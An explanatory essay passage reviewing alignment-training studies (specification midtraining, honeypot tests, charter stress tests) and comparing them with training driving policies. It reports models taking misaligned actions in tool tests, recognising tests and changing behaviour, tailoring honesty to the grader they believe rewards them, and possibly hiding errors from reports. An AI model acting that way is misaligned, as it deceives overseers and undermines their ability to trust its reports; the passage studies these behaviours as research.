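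The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the choice of situations, so breadth alone doesn't explain the advantage. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, higher than with the similar scenarios and plain correct actions.

Varying the environments also helped. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats, the models improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools had no use in those chats.

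In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained a specification and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. In tests with tools, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

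The documents can help because examples alone leave the purpose unclear, much as ordinary driving leaves the reward unclear. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. They then trained both models on identical statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions.

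These two studies share several researchers and a type of test, so they aren't fully independent. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took a different approach. They trained a model to show 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in realistic conversations from 12 fields. These conversations made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data, and a comparison model received only standard data.

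Jagadeesh and colleagues' trained model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When they limited the special training to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and cheating in code. They did not include a model trained on honeypots, so the study supports training on broad traits but does not show that it works better than training on narrow scenarios.

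### When principles fail to carry over

Other experiments have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well, and another on documents about systems that behaved badly. The documents shifted answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations in the expected direction. In more realistic chats, the two models mostly scored about the same, and in tests with tools, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents. The later training included mathematics and coding but no safety examples, which may partly explain why Kutasov and colleagues saw more lasting effects.

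Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later examples can override a principle. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world, where a charter set rules for fair allocation. The researchers trained a model on text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

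In another test, the examples demonstrated five of a charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Compliance improved less when the documents described those two rules without examples of anyone following them. Most of these results come from a simple task and one training run per condition, but they suggest that explanations don't substitute well for examples when the developer needs a specific behaviour.

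A model may do better when it can consult the principles as it works. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive with a request. These models followed unfamiliar principles better than models that received the principles as ordinary instructions, including in finance and medicine, which the training data did not cover.

Theory doesn't settle how far such skills extend. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) show how independent tests can provide rigorous evidence about the requirements a developer has listed. It remains an open question when success on those requirements extends to ones nobody listed. The same question is open for a car facing a type of emergency missing from its scenario set.

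### Where the comparison with driving fails

A driving policy can learn to rely on quirks of its simulator, and scenarios from another generator can expose the problem. A language model, unlike a driving policy, may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, even when the test is unfamiliar, especially if it has read about similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this by using models whose initial training ended before they published their honeypot scenarios.

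Unlike a driving policy, a language model may also adjust its behavior to what it thinks the tester wants. OpenAI trained models on documents describing a grader that rewarded either honesty or finishing the task by any means. In a coding test, a model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. The model's honesty depended on which grader it believed it had, and much more so late in reinforcement learning than earlier.

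A crash is also easier to define than a deceptive act. A simulator can detect contact between two vehicles, but when an agent leaves an error out of its report, it may be hiding the error or may have missed it. Researchers try to tell which by reading the agent's reasoning or asking another language model to judge, but both methods can mislead them. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training answers with the scoring model from Anthropic's ordinary training, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this scoring model was a poor judge of the right behaviour in honeypots.

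Language models can learn from written reasons, while the driving policies in the earlier comparisons learned from actions and rewards. So the success of the advice data doesn't show that a car could learn to handle a cut-in with fewer simulated cut-ins.
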